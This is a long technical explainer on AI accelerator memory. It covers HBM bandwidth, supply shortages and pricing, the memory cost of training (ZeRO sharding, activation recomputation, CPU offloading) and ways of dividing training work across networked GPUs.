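HBM stores data the same way ordinary DRAM does. Each bit sits in a cell with one transistor and one capacitor, and a freshly written capacitor holds only about 40,000 electrons. To read the cell, the memory chip connects the capacitor to a long, thin wire, which dilutes the charge, and an amplifier at the end of the wire detects what is left. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) notes that the cells are much alike in every current kind of DRAM. HBM therefore has to get its speed by reading many cells at once and sending the results over many wires.

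An HBM4 die, a single piece of silicon, has 256 banks, blocks of cells that can work in parallel, compared with 32 in a die of DDR5, the DRAM in current PCs and servers. Manufacturers stack up to 16 HBM dies on a base die and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon. ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports more than 20,000 of these wires in an HBM4 stack from SK hynix, the South Korean company that supplies much of NVIDIA's HBM. The stack and the GPU sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Because the distance is so short, thousands of separate connections can fit between them, and each bit takes little energy to send.

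The bandwidth of a stack follows from the number of data pins and the speed of each:

GB/s per stack = pins × gigabits per second per pin ÷ 8

At its standard speed, an HBM4 stack has a bandwidth of 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8, or 2,048 GB/s. The table uses the maximum figures that Ma and Patterson list for each generation.

| Generation | Year | Pins | Gb/s per pin | GB/s per stack | Capacity per stack | NVIDIA GPU |
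|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 128 | 4 GiB | – |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 1,024 | 2.4 | 307 | 8 GiB | V100, 4 stacks |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 1,024 | 3.6 | 461 | 24 GiB | A100, 5 stacks |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 | 24 GiB | H100, 5 stacks |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,024 | 9.8 | 1,254 | 48 GiB | Blackwell, 8 stacks |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 | 64 GiB | Rubin, 8 stacks |

Bandwidth per stack grew 16-fold in 13 years, or about 1.5 times every two years, close to the rate that Gholami and colleagues found for DRAM in general. Bandwidth per GPU grew faster because NVIDIA also added stacks. It rose 21-fold from the V100 to Rubin, as the number of stacks doubled, the number of pins on each stack doubled, and each pin ran 5.3 times as fast.

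NVIDIA used to run its memory below the maximum speed. The H100's five stacks could deliver 4.1 TB/s, but the chip gets 3.35. Rubin runs its memory faster than the standard 8 gigabits per second per pin, at which its eight stacks would deliver 16.4 TB/s. The current 19.2 TB/s requires about 9.4 gigabits per second per pin, and the earlier target of 22 TB/s required 10.8. According to Chu and colleagues, NVIDIA had advertised only 13 TB/s in 2025 and then asked suppliers for much faster pins to catch up with AMD's MI450. They reported in February 2026 that the suppliers were struggling and expected the first chips to deliver closer to 20 TB/s. In October, Amir (2026) reported the cut to 19.2 TB/s in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*.

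### Why more bandwidth is hard to get

Adding stacks is the simplest way to increase bandwidth, but each one needs space beside the GPU. In current designs, the GPU connects to memory along its edges. An HBM4 stack measures about 13 by 11 millimetres, so four in a row take up at least 44 millimetres. Doubling a chip's length and width would quadruple its area, and with it the room for arithmetic, but only double the length of its edges. Rubin already joins two dies of about the largest size that chipmaking machines can print. Going further requires larger interposers, which Micron says the industry is developing.

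Adding pins to a stack requires more vertical wires and more circuitry on every die, which leaves less room for memory cells. Faster pins use more power and, as Rubin's suppliers found, are hard to produce reliably. Adding dies to a stack increases its capacity more than its bandwidth, because all the dies share the same pins to the GPU.

The height of a stack is also limited, because it has to fit in the same package as the GPU. SK hynix's HBM4 is 775 microns high. To fit 16 dies into a space built for 12, the company had to cut the thickness of the dies, the gaps between them and the spacing of their connections roughly in half. Heat from the lower dies has to escape through the ones above, and SK hynix expects this to become the main constraint at 20 or more dies. It proposes hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper without solder, to save height and conduct heat better. Micron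 considers 16 dies feasible. At 20, it sees unsolved problems of heat, mechanical strength and manufacturing yield, according to iTiger's *Custom Architectures and Vertical Stacking Take Center Stage as HBM Evolution Accelerates*.

Yield, the share of products that work, falls as more dies are added to a stack. If a manufacturer added each die without a fault 99% of the time, for example, 89% of 12-die stacks would work, 85% of 16-die stacks and 82% of 20-die stacks. One fault can waste all the silicon in the stack. An undetected fault could also ruin a package with an expensive GPU and seven good stacks, so SK hynix tests each stack before it leaves the factory.

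Steady progress is more likely than a sudden stop, because engineers have overcome the same kinds of obstacles in each earlier generation, though at growing expense. Ma and Patterson propose flash-based memory and stacking memory with processors as alternatives, but neither would ease the constraints on HBM supply soon.

### Three times the silicon

Raghu Sreeramaneni, a memory designer at Micron, said at Hot Chips that HBM needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* adds that he did not expect the ratio to fall without a loss of performance. In 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote that an HBM die was twice the size of a DDR die with the same capacity. Faulty stacks and the rest of the manufacturing process probably account for much of the difference between the twofold die size and the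 threefold wafer area.

Each Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM, which takes as much wafer area as 864 GB of DDR5, enough for 27 PCs with 32 GB each. Micron estimates that memory makes up around 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPU dies. But HBM sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5, so a wafer of HBM still brings in roughly 1.7 times as much revenue as a wafer of DDR5, before packaging costs.

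Denser cells once allowed memory makers to produce more memory from the same number of wafers. Patel and colleagues calculate that DRAM density used to grow about 100-fold per decade but only doubled in the last decade. To increase output much today, a manufacturer has to build another factory or take capacity from other products.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM rose from about half of component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025. Together, NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. These figures cover only the chips, not racks, networks or buildings.

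HBM was getting more expensive even before the shortage. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose about 1.35-fold from 2023 to 2025. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a *Korea Economic Daily* projection that the contract price of a 36 GB stack could rise from $600 to $1,300. That would raise the cost of the eight stacks on a Rubin GPU from $4,800 to $10,400.

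The extra $5,600 would not by itself price developers out. If NVIDIA passed it on without a markup, it would add about 16 cents an hour over four years of constant use, which is under 5% of the $3.57 an hour that Ibarra and colleagues calculate. A markup would make the increase larger, but it would still be small compared with what developers would lose by having no GPU.

The price rises have affected other buyers more. Conventional DRAM contract prices rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58–63% in the second and 13–18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware, so they more than tripled in nine months. The increases also disrupted NVIDIA's plans for Rubin CPX, a cheaper chip for prefill. It was supposed to use graphics memory instead of HBM, since prefill needs less bandwidth. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA began looking at HBM versions, in part because more expensive DRAM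 had removed much of the saving.

### Slow memory and scarce memory

A Rubin GPU cannot ship without its eight stacks of HBM, so a shortage of HBM reduces the number of chips that manufacturers can build. This affects all work that uses the chips, including pre-training runs that are entirely compute-bound, whereas low bandwidth per chip slows only memory-bound work.

In 2025, the shortage of HBM limited how many AI chips the industry could make more than the supply of advanced logic wafers, the silicon for processors, did. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used over 90% of the world's HBM by value that year, but only about 12% of the most advanced logic wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone and PC makers, but there were almost no other HBM buyers to outbid. The 90% figure depends on assumed prices and on Micron's figures for the size of the market, though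 it would have to be far too high to change this conclusion.

The earlier bottleneck, which Epoch AI dates to late 2024 and early 2025, was advanced packaging, the step that joins the GPU and its memory on an interposer. It eased as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC added capacity, and HBM then became the scarcer component. Logic chips may be the next bottleneck, since Rubin uses a newer manufacturing process in which AI chips will take a larger share of the wafers.

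Chipmakers can stretch a limited supply of HBM by accepting slower memory or putting less of it on each chip. NVIDIA's 13% cut to Rubin's bandwidth made the chip slower at memory-bound work, but Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026) argues that the purpose was to let more of the suppliers' stacks qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* describes designs for the next chip with as little as 192 GB. The HBM needed for 100,000 chips with 288 GB each would be enough for 150,000 chips with 192 GB. A forecast based only on the number of chips would show a 50% gain, even though each chip could hold less of a model.

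Total bandwidth has nevertheless grown very fast. Epoch AI calculated in April 2026 that the AI chips shipped since 2022 had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s (range 68 to 75 million), growing by a factor of 4.1 a year (range 4.0 to 4.5). This total equals the bandwidth of about 21 million H100s and is a rough guide to how many AI agents the world could run. It includes all shipped chips, some of which may be waiting for a data centre or out of use.

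Bandwidth per chip explains only a small part of this growth. It doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4 times a year, so the other factor of 2.9 has to come mainly from shipping more chips. That pace will be hard to keep up. The whole HBM market grew 1.9 times, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, according to Micron figures that Epoch AI uses, and some of that increase came from higher prices. The American designers could grow faster than the market by buying a rising share of the HBM. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38% of it went to other buyers, including Chinese companies stockpiling ahead of US export controls, according to Epoch AI. Now that the designers' share is above 90%, how fast they can grow depends almost entirely on how fast the memory makers expand.

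### When the shortage might end

Forecasts of when the memory shortage will end have moved later. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the bottleneck was expected to last through 2027. In August, Han (2026) reported in *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* that manufacturers had already allocated much of their 2027 capacity. In October, SK hynix warned that the shortage could last through 2030, as Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*.

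SK hynix also said that customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could ship and that its output was effectively sold out through 2029, though this counts demand still under negotiation. According to Nexithon Technologies, SK hynix's long-term agreements with 14 customers cover a little more than half of its planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, so a large part of the sales it describes as sold out could still fall through. Faisal (2026), in *AI Ate the Memory Market*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that of the other two suppliers, Samsung has sold its 2027 supply of HBM and Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory.

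Memory makers benefit when customers expect memory to stay scarce, because those customers sign longer contracts at higher prices. The industry also has a 50-year history of shortages turning into gluts. SK hynix made an operating profit of 80% of its revenue in the third quarter, which gives it and its competitors a strong incentive to expand. Ganglani reports that SK hynix will invest 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) or more in capacity in 2026, roughly a third more than in 2025. But new factories take years to build, and the extra spending is modest given that demand is twice the available supply.

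Weaker demand is therefore more likely than new supply to ease the shortage before 2028. Investors seem to take that possibility seriously. SK hynix's shares rose sharply on the day of its October results but were still down by just over half from their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that delays in data centre construction and doubts about returns will slow AI spending. If the shortage ended this way, HBM would be easier to buy, but developers would be building fewer data centres to put it in.

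## Memory capacity and transfers between CPU and GPU

Memory bandwidth matters only if the data fits within the memory's capacity, the number of bytes it can hold. One Rubin GPU can run a 70-billion-parameter model because its 288 GB of HBM can hold the 140 GB of weights. It cannot train the model, because training also stores several other numbers for every weight.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

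Developers usually train in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which are fast, but the weight update uses 32-bit numbers, because many updates are too small to change a 16-bit weight. The most common update rule, or optimizer, is Adam. For each weight it keeps a running average of past gradients (the momentum) and a running average of their squares (the variance). Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted the bytes this takes:

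| Stored for each weight | Bytes | For 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weight | 2 | 140 GB |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 | 140 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the weight | 4 | 280 GB |
| 32-bit momentum | 4 | 280 GB |
| 32-bit variance | 4 | 280 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

The three 32-bit entries, called the optimizer state, take up 840 GB, six times as much as the weights that the model computes with. The total of 1.12 TB nearly fills the memory of four Rubin GPUs. In a mixture-of-experts model, every expert needs 16 bytes per weight, even if few tokens use it. A model with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters therefore needs about 45 TB, more than two full Rubin racks hold.

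*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses 16 bytes per parameter, but the number depends on the training recipe. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) counts 20 bytes because it includes a 32-bit gradient. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the 32-bit copy of the weights and counts 12. For a model with 70 billion parameters, these counts give a range of 840 GB to 1.4 TB. Developers can also store the optimizer state at lower precision, as NVIDIA did in a test described in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*.

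### Sharding the model over many GPUs

In plain data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and processes its own share of the batch. ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues introduced in 2019, divides, or shards, the weights, gradients and optimizer state so that each GPU stores only a part. It has three stages, each sharding more than the one before.

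The table shows how this affects the 70-billion-parameter model on 1,008 GPUs, assuming each GPU processes its tokens in a single pass.

| What the GPUs shard | Stored per GPU | Sent per GPU per step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,120 GB | 280 GB |
| Optimizer state (stage 1) | 281 GB | 280 GB |
| Gradients as well (stage 2) | 141 GB | 280 GB |
| Weights as well (stage 3) | 1.1 GB | 420 GB |

Stages 1 and 2 save memory without adding traffic. In plain data parallelism, the GPUs first add up the gradients so that each GPU has the total for one slice of the model, then send these totals to one another. Each of the two rounds moves about 140 GB per GPU. With sharding, each GPU updates its own slice between the rounds, and the second round carries the new weights, which take up the same number of bytes as the gradients they replace.

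In stage 3, no GPU keeps all the weights, so the GPUs have to gather each layer's weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, and then add up the gradients. This adds a round of communication and increases traffic by 50% over the earlier stages, but the memory each GPU needs keeps shrinking as the developer adds GPUs.

The extra traffic can far exceed 50% if each GPU splits its tokens into microbatches and gathers the weights again for each one. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* reports that with full sharding, training slowed as the developers added experts, even though the arithmetic per token hardly changed. They switched to keeping each expert's weights on a fixed GPU, sharding the optimizer state, and combining gradients once per step.

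### Recomputing activations

The backward pass also needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, called activations. Their size grows with the number of tokens a GPU processes at once. GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs 24 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, and a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each adds about 60 GB of activations.

Activation recomputation reduces this memory use by doing more arithmetic. During the forward pass, the GPU saves only a few results, such as the input to each layer, and discards the rest. During the backward pass, it recomputes the discarded results by rerunning the forward pass from the nearest saved one. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that this reduces GPT-2's 60 GB of activations to about 8 GB but requires 33% more arithmetic. Under the 6-FLOP rule, the second forward pass adds 2 FLOP to the original 6. MFU counts only the original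 6, so a GPU using recomputation has to run at 53% of its peak to reach an MFU of 40%.

*Supercharging Olmo-core* measured the trade-off between memory and speed on NVIDIA's B300. Recomputing activations in every block of the model cut activation memory by nearly two-thirds and peak memory use by about a quarter, but training ran about a fifth slower. Developers therefore recompute as little as they can. When NVIDIA tuned training for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, it recomputed one kind of operation on its GB200 chips and four kinds on the older H100, which has less memory. A shortage of memory capacity can thus slow a run that is entirely compute-bound.

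### Three paths to memory

CPU memory (RAM) is cheaper than HBM and easier to add, so developers with too little HBM often move data to RAM, a technique called offloading. How well offloading works depends on how fast the CPU reads RAM, how fast data moves between the CPU and GPU, and how fast the GPU reads HBM.

In most servers, data moves between CPU and GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards. NVIDIA also sells CPUs and GPUs joined by a faster direct link, NVLink-C2C. The GH200 combines one Grace CPU with one GPU of the H100's generation, and Vera Rubin combines one Vera CPU with two GPUs. The first two rows below use figures from Yuan and colleagues and from *SuperOffload* (Lian, Ruwase and colleagues, 2025). The last row uses NVIDIA's specifications, including a bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s for the Vera CPU's RAM.

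| System | CPU and its RAM | CPU and GPU, one way | GPU and HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 with PCIe Gen5 | About 200 GB/s | 64 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| GH200 | 500 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s |
| Vera Rubin, per GPU | 600 GB/s | 450 GB/s | 19,200 GB/s |

Data moving from CPU RAM to the GPU uses the first two paths, so the slower one limits the transfer speed. With PCIe, the link is the slower one. In the other two systems, the link is nearly as fast as the RAM, so a faster link would help little unless the RAM were faster too.

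Published comparisons often mix one-way and two-way speeds. Lian and colleagues describe the GH200's link as 30 times as fast as traditional PCIe, but that figure compares 900 GB/s for both directions combined with about 32 GB/s for one. The link is 14 times as fast as PCIe Gen4 and 7 times as fast as Gen5 when both directions are counted for each.

Actual transfers are slower than the specifications. A copy over PCIe Gen5 reached 53 GB/s in the Olmo-core tests, compared with the specified 64 GB/s. On the GH200, small transfers can run at 50 GB/s, and the link reaches full speed only with blocks of about 64 MB. GPUs may also have to share bandwidth to CPU memory. In NVIDIA's older DGX-2 server, according to Rajbhandari and colleagues, a single GPU could read CPU memory at 12 GB/s, but 16 GPUs reading at once got 3 GB/s each.

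### ZeRO-Offload and ZeRO-Infinity

Ren, Rajbhandari and colleagues (2021), in *ZeRO-Offload*, moved the weight update to the CPU along with the data it uses. The GPU keeps only the 16-bit weights, and a training step goes as follows:

1. The GPU runs the forward pass, which needs nothing from the CPU.
2. During the backward pass, the GPU sends each gradient to CPU RAM as soon as it is ready, while it computes the next ones.
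3. The CPU runs Adam, reading and rewriting the 32-bit weights, momentum and variance in its own RAM.
4. The CPU converts the new weights to 16 bits and sends them to the GPU.

This division gives the GPU the forward and backward passes, which would overwhelm a CPU, and gives the CPU the update, which takes little arithmetic. It also keeps traffic low. Gradients travel to the CPU and new weights travel back, which takes at least 4 bytes per parameter at 16 bits each. Ren and colleagues show that no other division with this minimum traffic frees as much GPU memory. The GPU stores 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16, and on a V100 with 32 GB the largest trainable model grew from 1.4 billion parameters to 13 billion.

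With ZeRO-Infinity, the weights no longer have to fit on the GPU. It shards the weights, gradients and optimizer states over the GPUs as in ZeRO's stage 3, but keeps the shards in CPU RAM or on solid-state drives. Before a layer runs, each GPU fetches its slice of that layer over its own PCIe link, and the GPUs then exchange slices to assemble the whole layer. They discard the layer after using it and fetch it again for the backward pass, then add up the gradients and send slices of the sum back. While one layer is running, ZeRO-Infinity moves later ones from drive to CPU, from CPU to GPU, and between GPUs.

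Using every link at once gives a total of 48 GB/s in a DGX-2, compared with 12 GB/s if one GPU fetched the layer and passed it on. Across 64 such servers, the total exceeds 3 TB/s. With this method, Rajbhandari and colleagues fitted a model of 32 trillion parameters on 512 V100s and reached 25 × 10^15 FLOP/s on that hardware. But a model that fits may still be far too large to train. At that speed, training that model on just one token per parameter would take about 7,800 years.

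### How large a batch hides the transfers

If a developer offloads the optimizer for the 70-billion-parameter model from a GPU to the CPU over PCIe Gen5, sending 140 GB of gradients takes 2.2 seconds, and returning the new weights takes another 2.2. At the speed of an H100's HBM, the same 140 GB would take 0.04 seconds.

For the optimizer update, the CPU has to read 840 GB of state from its RAM and write 840 GB back, which takes 8.4 seconds at 200 GB/s. The update can therefore take longer than both transfers over the PCIe link combined, although most work on offloading concentrates on that link.

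The GPU loses no time if it has at least 8.4 seconds of arithmetic to do meanwhile. Each parameter takes 6 FLOP per token and 24 bytes of RAM traffic per step, so the model's size cancels out:

tokens per step needed to hide the update = 4 × achieved FLOP/s ÷ CPU RAM bandwidth

The table applies this to one GPU running at 40% of its 16-bit peak. The times are for 70 billion parameters, though in the last two systems that many would not fit in the memory of one GPU and its share of CPU RAM.

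| System | Gradients over the link | Update in CPU RAM | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 with PCIe Gen5 | 2.2 s | 8.4 s | 8,000 |
| GH200 | 0.3 s | 3.4 s | 3,200 |
| Vera Rubin | 0.3 s | 2.8 s | 10,700 |

Rubin's link to the CPU is seven times as fast as the H200's, but Rubin still needs a larger batch because its arithmetic is four times as fast and its share of CPU RAM bandwidth is only three times as large. Real CPUs take somewhat longer than the formula predicts. Lian and colleagues updated 8 billion parameters in 0.61 seconds on the GH200, for which the formula gives a minimum of 0.38 seconds. PyTorch's standard version of Adam took 1.83 seconds.

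The GPU can use this time only if it has work to do before the new weights arrive. In the basic ZeRO-Offload schedule it has none, because the next forward pass needs those weights. If the GPU waits for the update, it needs nine times as many tokens, or about 72,000 on the H200, for the wait to take no more than a tenth of the step. Ren and colleagues avoid this wait by having the GPU start the next step with weights that are one update old while the CPU works on the latest gradients. This changes the training procedure, but in their tests it did not reduce accuracy if it began after the first few dozen steps.

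### Offloading over a direct link

On the GH200, Lian and colleagues found that ZeRO-Offload left the GPU idle for 40–50% of each step, despite the fast link between CPU and GPU. One reason is gradient clipping, a safeguard that shrinks all the gradients if their combined size is too large. The CPU needs every gradient to compute that size, so it cannot start updating the parameters until the last one arrives.

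SuperOffload starts the optimizer update before checking whether the gradients need clipping. If they do, it undoes the update and repeats it with clipped gradients. In a run with a 175-billion-parameter model, this happened in only 0.12% of the steps after the first thousand. SuperOffload also keeps the optimizer state for the last gradients on the GPU, so the next step does not have to wait for a round trip to the CPU. It sends numbers over the link in 32-bit form because converting them on the CPU takes longer than moving the extra bytes.

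With all these changes, training speed for a 5-billion-parameter model rose from 116 × 10^12 to 239 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is still only 24% of the chip's peak. SuperOffload was up to 67% faster than training without offloading, partly because the space it freed let the GPU skip recomputation. Utilisation was higher with very long texts, which give the GPU more arithmetic per weight. On eight GH200s, a 13-billion-parameter model reached 55% MFU with texts of a million tokens.

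MegaTrain goes further and keeps nothing permanently on the GPU. It alternates between two buffers, loading one layer's weights while the GPU computes with the previous layer's. On a GH200, Yuan and colleagues measured 284 × 10^12 FLOP/s for a 7-billion-parameter model and over 250 × 10^12 for a 32-billion-parameter model. Without the second buffer, speed fell by 31%. On an H200 with 1.5 TB of CPU RAM, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model. It needs 1.44 TB at 12 bytes per parameter and would not have fitted at 16. *Horizon-LM* (2026), which describes a very similar system, concludes that CPU memory rather than GPU memory limits the size of model that one machine can train.

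*Horizon-LM* also reports up to 12.2 times the speed of ZeRO's stage 3 with offloading on an A100. The ratio is this high largely because the baseline is slow. MegaTrain's tests on the same type of chip show the same ratio for a 14-billion-parameter model, with the older software running at 10 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 3% of the chip's peak.

These systems are useful for adapting an existing model, which takes far fewer tokens than pre-training. MegaTrain processed about 6,000 tokens per second with the 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 100 million tokens would take under five hours, but the 15 trillion used for Llama 3 would take 79 years.

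### Launching work and storing paused conversations

Even without offloading, the CPU has work to do during training. It loads the training data, which is easy for text because a batch of 4 million tokens is about 16 MB at four bytes per token. Submitting every kernel to the GPU is harder, and the GPU sits idle if it finishes kernels faster than the CPU can submit them.

CPU overhead limits training more as GPUs get faster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models* identifies it as the main bottleneck in 8-bit training on Blackwell. In a test in *Supercharging Olmo-core*, a short 8-bit operation ran more slowly than its 16-bit equivalent when the CPU launched each kernel separately. When the GPU replayed a recorded sequence of kernels, the 8-bit version was more than twice as fast. NVIDIA's software uses such recordings, called CUDA Graphs, which make it about 10% faster on DeepSeek-V3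 but use about 7 GB of extra memory.

During inference, CPU memory can hold KV caches that don't fit in the GPU's HBM. These caches grow with the length of the text. Llama 3 70B stores about 0.33 MB per token at 16 bits, so a 100,000-token conversation takes about 33 GB. When an AI agent pauses to run a program or a search, its cache occupies HBM that other users could use. *More Performance From Every Byte* (Elmeleegy, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's software moves paused caches to CPU memory or shared storage and brings them back before the agent resumes.

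Moving the 33 GB cache from CPU memory back to HBM over Rubin's link takes about 0.07 seconds. Recomputing it would take one GPU at least 9 seconds at 40% of its peak. The cache has to be back in HBM before the model can generate text at full speed, because the GPU reads all of it for every new token. Each read takes 1.7 milliseconds from HBM and over 70 milliseconds from CPU memory.

Elmeleegy, who writes for NVIDIA, argues that more HBM per GPU would often be wasted, because the additional users it could hold would also share the GPU's bandwidth. NVIDIA has an interest in this argument while HBM is scarce, but the reasoning holds for a GPU whose bandwidth is already fully used. In *FengHuang*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) treat capacity as a separate problem. They calculate that GPU compute per gigabyte of memory rose about 34-fold from the V100 to the GB200, so operators who need more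 memory have to buy compute they cannot use. That figure probably compares different number formats, because at 16 bits the rise from a 32 GB V100 to Rubin is only about 3.6-fold. They propose a large pool of cheaper memory shared by several GPUs. In simulations this halved the number of GPUs needed, but they have not built it.

### Offloading in frontier training

The largest training runs gain little from moving the optimizer state to CPU memory. With full sharding over 1,008 Rubin GPUs, the 70-billion-parameter model's optimizer state takes 0.8 GB of each GPU's 288 GB. Offloading would barely slow training, since the 504 CPUs could together update the state in about 3 milliseconds of a one-second step, but it would free hardly any GPU memory.

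Offloading is more useful for large mixture-of-experts models on fewer GPUs. DeepSeek-V3's optimizer state at 32 bits takes up 31 GB per GPU on 256 GPUs. NVIDIA offloaded it in a test on 256 GB200s, which have a direct link between CPU and GPU, and reached 1,048 × 10^12 FLOP/s per GPU. Its setup for 1,024 H100s did not use offloading. *HyperOffload* (2026) automates this choice. It moves the optimizer state out of GPU memory between updates and fetches it back in time for the next one, unless the interval is too short for the transfer to be worthwhile.

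Activations are a bigger problem, because their size depends on how many tokens each GPU processes and does not shrink when a developer shards the model over more GPUs. *Supercharging Olmo-core* considered moving them to CPU memory instead of recomputing them. A B300 produces activations six to seven times as fast as PCIe Gen5 can transfer them, so it could offload at most about a sixth of them. That would free about 5 GB, less than a fifth of what recomputation frees, and the developers rejected the idea.

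A direct link between CPU and GPU comes closer to carrying all the activations, but it may still be too slow. If activation traffic rises in proportion to 16-bit arithmetic speed, a Rubin GPU would produce about 600 GB/s of activations, while its link carries 450 GB/s. Developers can still offload just the few activations that recomputation starts from, which would need only about 10 GB/s for a model with 8,192 numbers per token. This would free GPU memory, but the GPU would still have to recompute the other activations.

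## Network bandwidth between chips in one cluster

Sharding a model over many GPUs solves the memory problem, but the GPUs then have to exchange data at every step. With the 70-billion-parameter model on 1,008 Rubin GPUs, each GPU receives at least 280 GB per step. If all of it came from other racks, at 225 GB/s in one direction, the transfer would take 1.2 seconds, compared with about one second for the arithmetic. Developers avoid such delays by choosing how to divide the work and which links carry which data.

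### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are only four basic ways to divide work among GPUs. A developer can split a matrix multiplication by its tokens or by its weights, and can assign whole multiplications to different GPUs by layer or by expert.

| Method | What each GPU holds | What the GPUs exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | All the weights, some of the tokens | Gradients and updated weights | Once per update |
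| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every weight matrix | Partial results for every token | In every layer, in both passes |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Each token's row of numbers | At each boundary between stages, in both passes |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens and the experts' results | In every layer with experts, in both passes |

In data parallelism, the copies of the model have to add up their gradients. With D copies, each one receives:

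words per update = 2 × parameters × (D − 1) ÷ D

A word is one number of any length, so with many copies this comes to about two words per parameter. The factor of two arises because getting the full sum of a gradient to any one of D copies takes at least D − 1 messages, and delivering it to the others takes another D − 1. Network switches that add up numbers in transit can roughly halve the data the GPUs have to receive.

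For the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, the transfer is 280 GB. A 400-gigabit network card, the usual kind in H100 clusters, carries 50 GB/s each way, so the transfer takes 5.6 seconds. If eight GPUs share one copy of the model and each has its own card, each receives 35 GB, which takes 0.7 seconds. GPUs that each hold a full copy can reduce network traffic by the same amount if they first add up their gradients over the fast links inside the server. Anthony and colleagues describe communication software that works at these two levels.

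Tensor parallelism gives each GPU a slice of every weight matrix. A slice produces only part of each result, so the GPUs have to add up their partial results before the next layer can start. With T GPUs, each one receives:

words per update = 4 × layers × tokens × width × (T − 1) ÷ T

In a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 (the number of values in each token's row), the size of Llama 3 70B, eight GPUs each receive 4.6 MB per token. An H100 running at 40% of its peak needs 131 microseconds for its share of that token's arithmetic. The transfer takes 10 microseconds over NVLink, at 450 GB/s each way, but 92 over the network. Most models exchange partial results twice per layer, once after attention and once after the other multiplications, which doubles both transfer times. The network transfer would then take about 184 microseconds, longer than the arithmetic.

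In pipeline parallelism, each GPU passes each token's row on to the GPU with the next layers. At 16 bits, this is 16 KB per token in the forward pass and another 16 KB in the backward pass, about 140 times less than the traffic in the tensor example. The drawback is idle time. The last stage cannot start until the first microbatch has passed through all the others, and the first stage has to wait in the same way during the backward pass. For P stages and m microbatches:

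idle fraction = (P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)

With 16 stages, the GPUs are idle 48% of the time if there are 16 microbatches and 19% if there are 64. Interleaving reduces idle time further by giving each GPU several separate groups of layers, so that every microbatch passes through it several times. With four groups per GPU, m is multiplied by four in the formula and idle time falls from 19% to under 6%, but traffic quadruples. Developers can also postpone computing the weight gradients, which no other stage needs, until a GPU would otherwise be idle. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a schedule that removes all the idle time this way, given at least 2P − 1 microbatches and about twice the memory that interleaving needs.

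In expert parallelism, a token that uses only one expert can move to that expert's GPU and continue from there. If a token uses eight experts, its GPU sends out eight copies of the token's activation vector and receives eight results to combine, which can be 16 times as much traffic.

### Hiding the traffic behind arithmetic

GPUs can compute and communicate at the same time, so a transfer slows training only if it takes longer than the arithmetic available to cover it. In data parallelism, the GPUs can exchange a layer's gradients while the backward pass works on earlier layers, and gather its new weights while the forward pass works its way towards it. At 16 bits, each parameter needs 4 bytes of traffic per update and 6 FLOP per token, so the size of a dense model cancels out:

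tokens per copy needed = 2/3 × achieved FLOP/s ÷ network bandwidth

Both rates are totals for the GPUs that share the copy. For H100s at 40% of their peak, the formula gives a minimum of about 5,300 tokens. The forward pass does only a third of the arithmetic but has to hide half of the traffic, so hiding all of the traffic takes about 8,000 tokens. Rubin needs slightly fewer tokens because it has 4.5 times the H100's network bandwidth but only four times its 16-bit arithmetic rate.

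A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, because the GPUs exchange gradients for all its weights, not just the ones each token uses. The number of tokens needed is multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters, which is about 18 for DeepSeek-V3.

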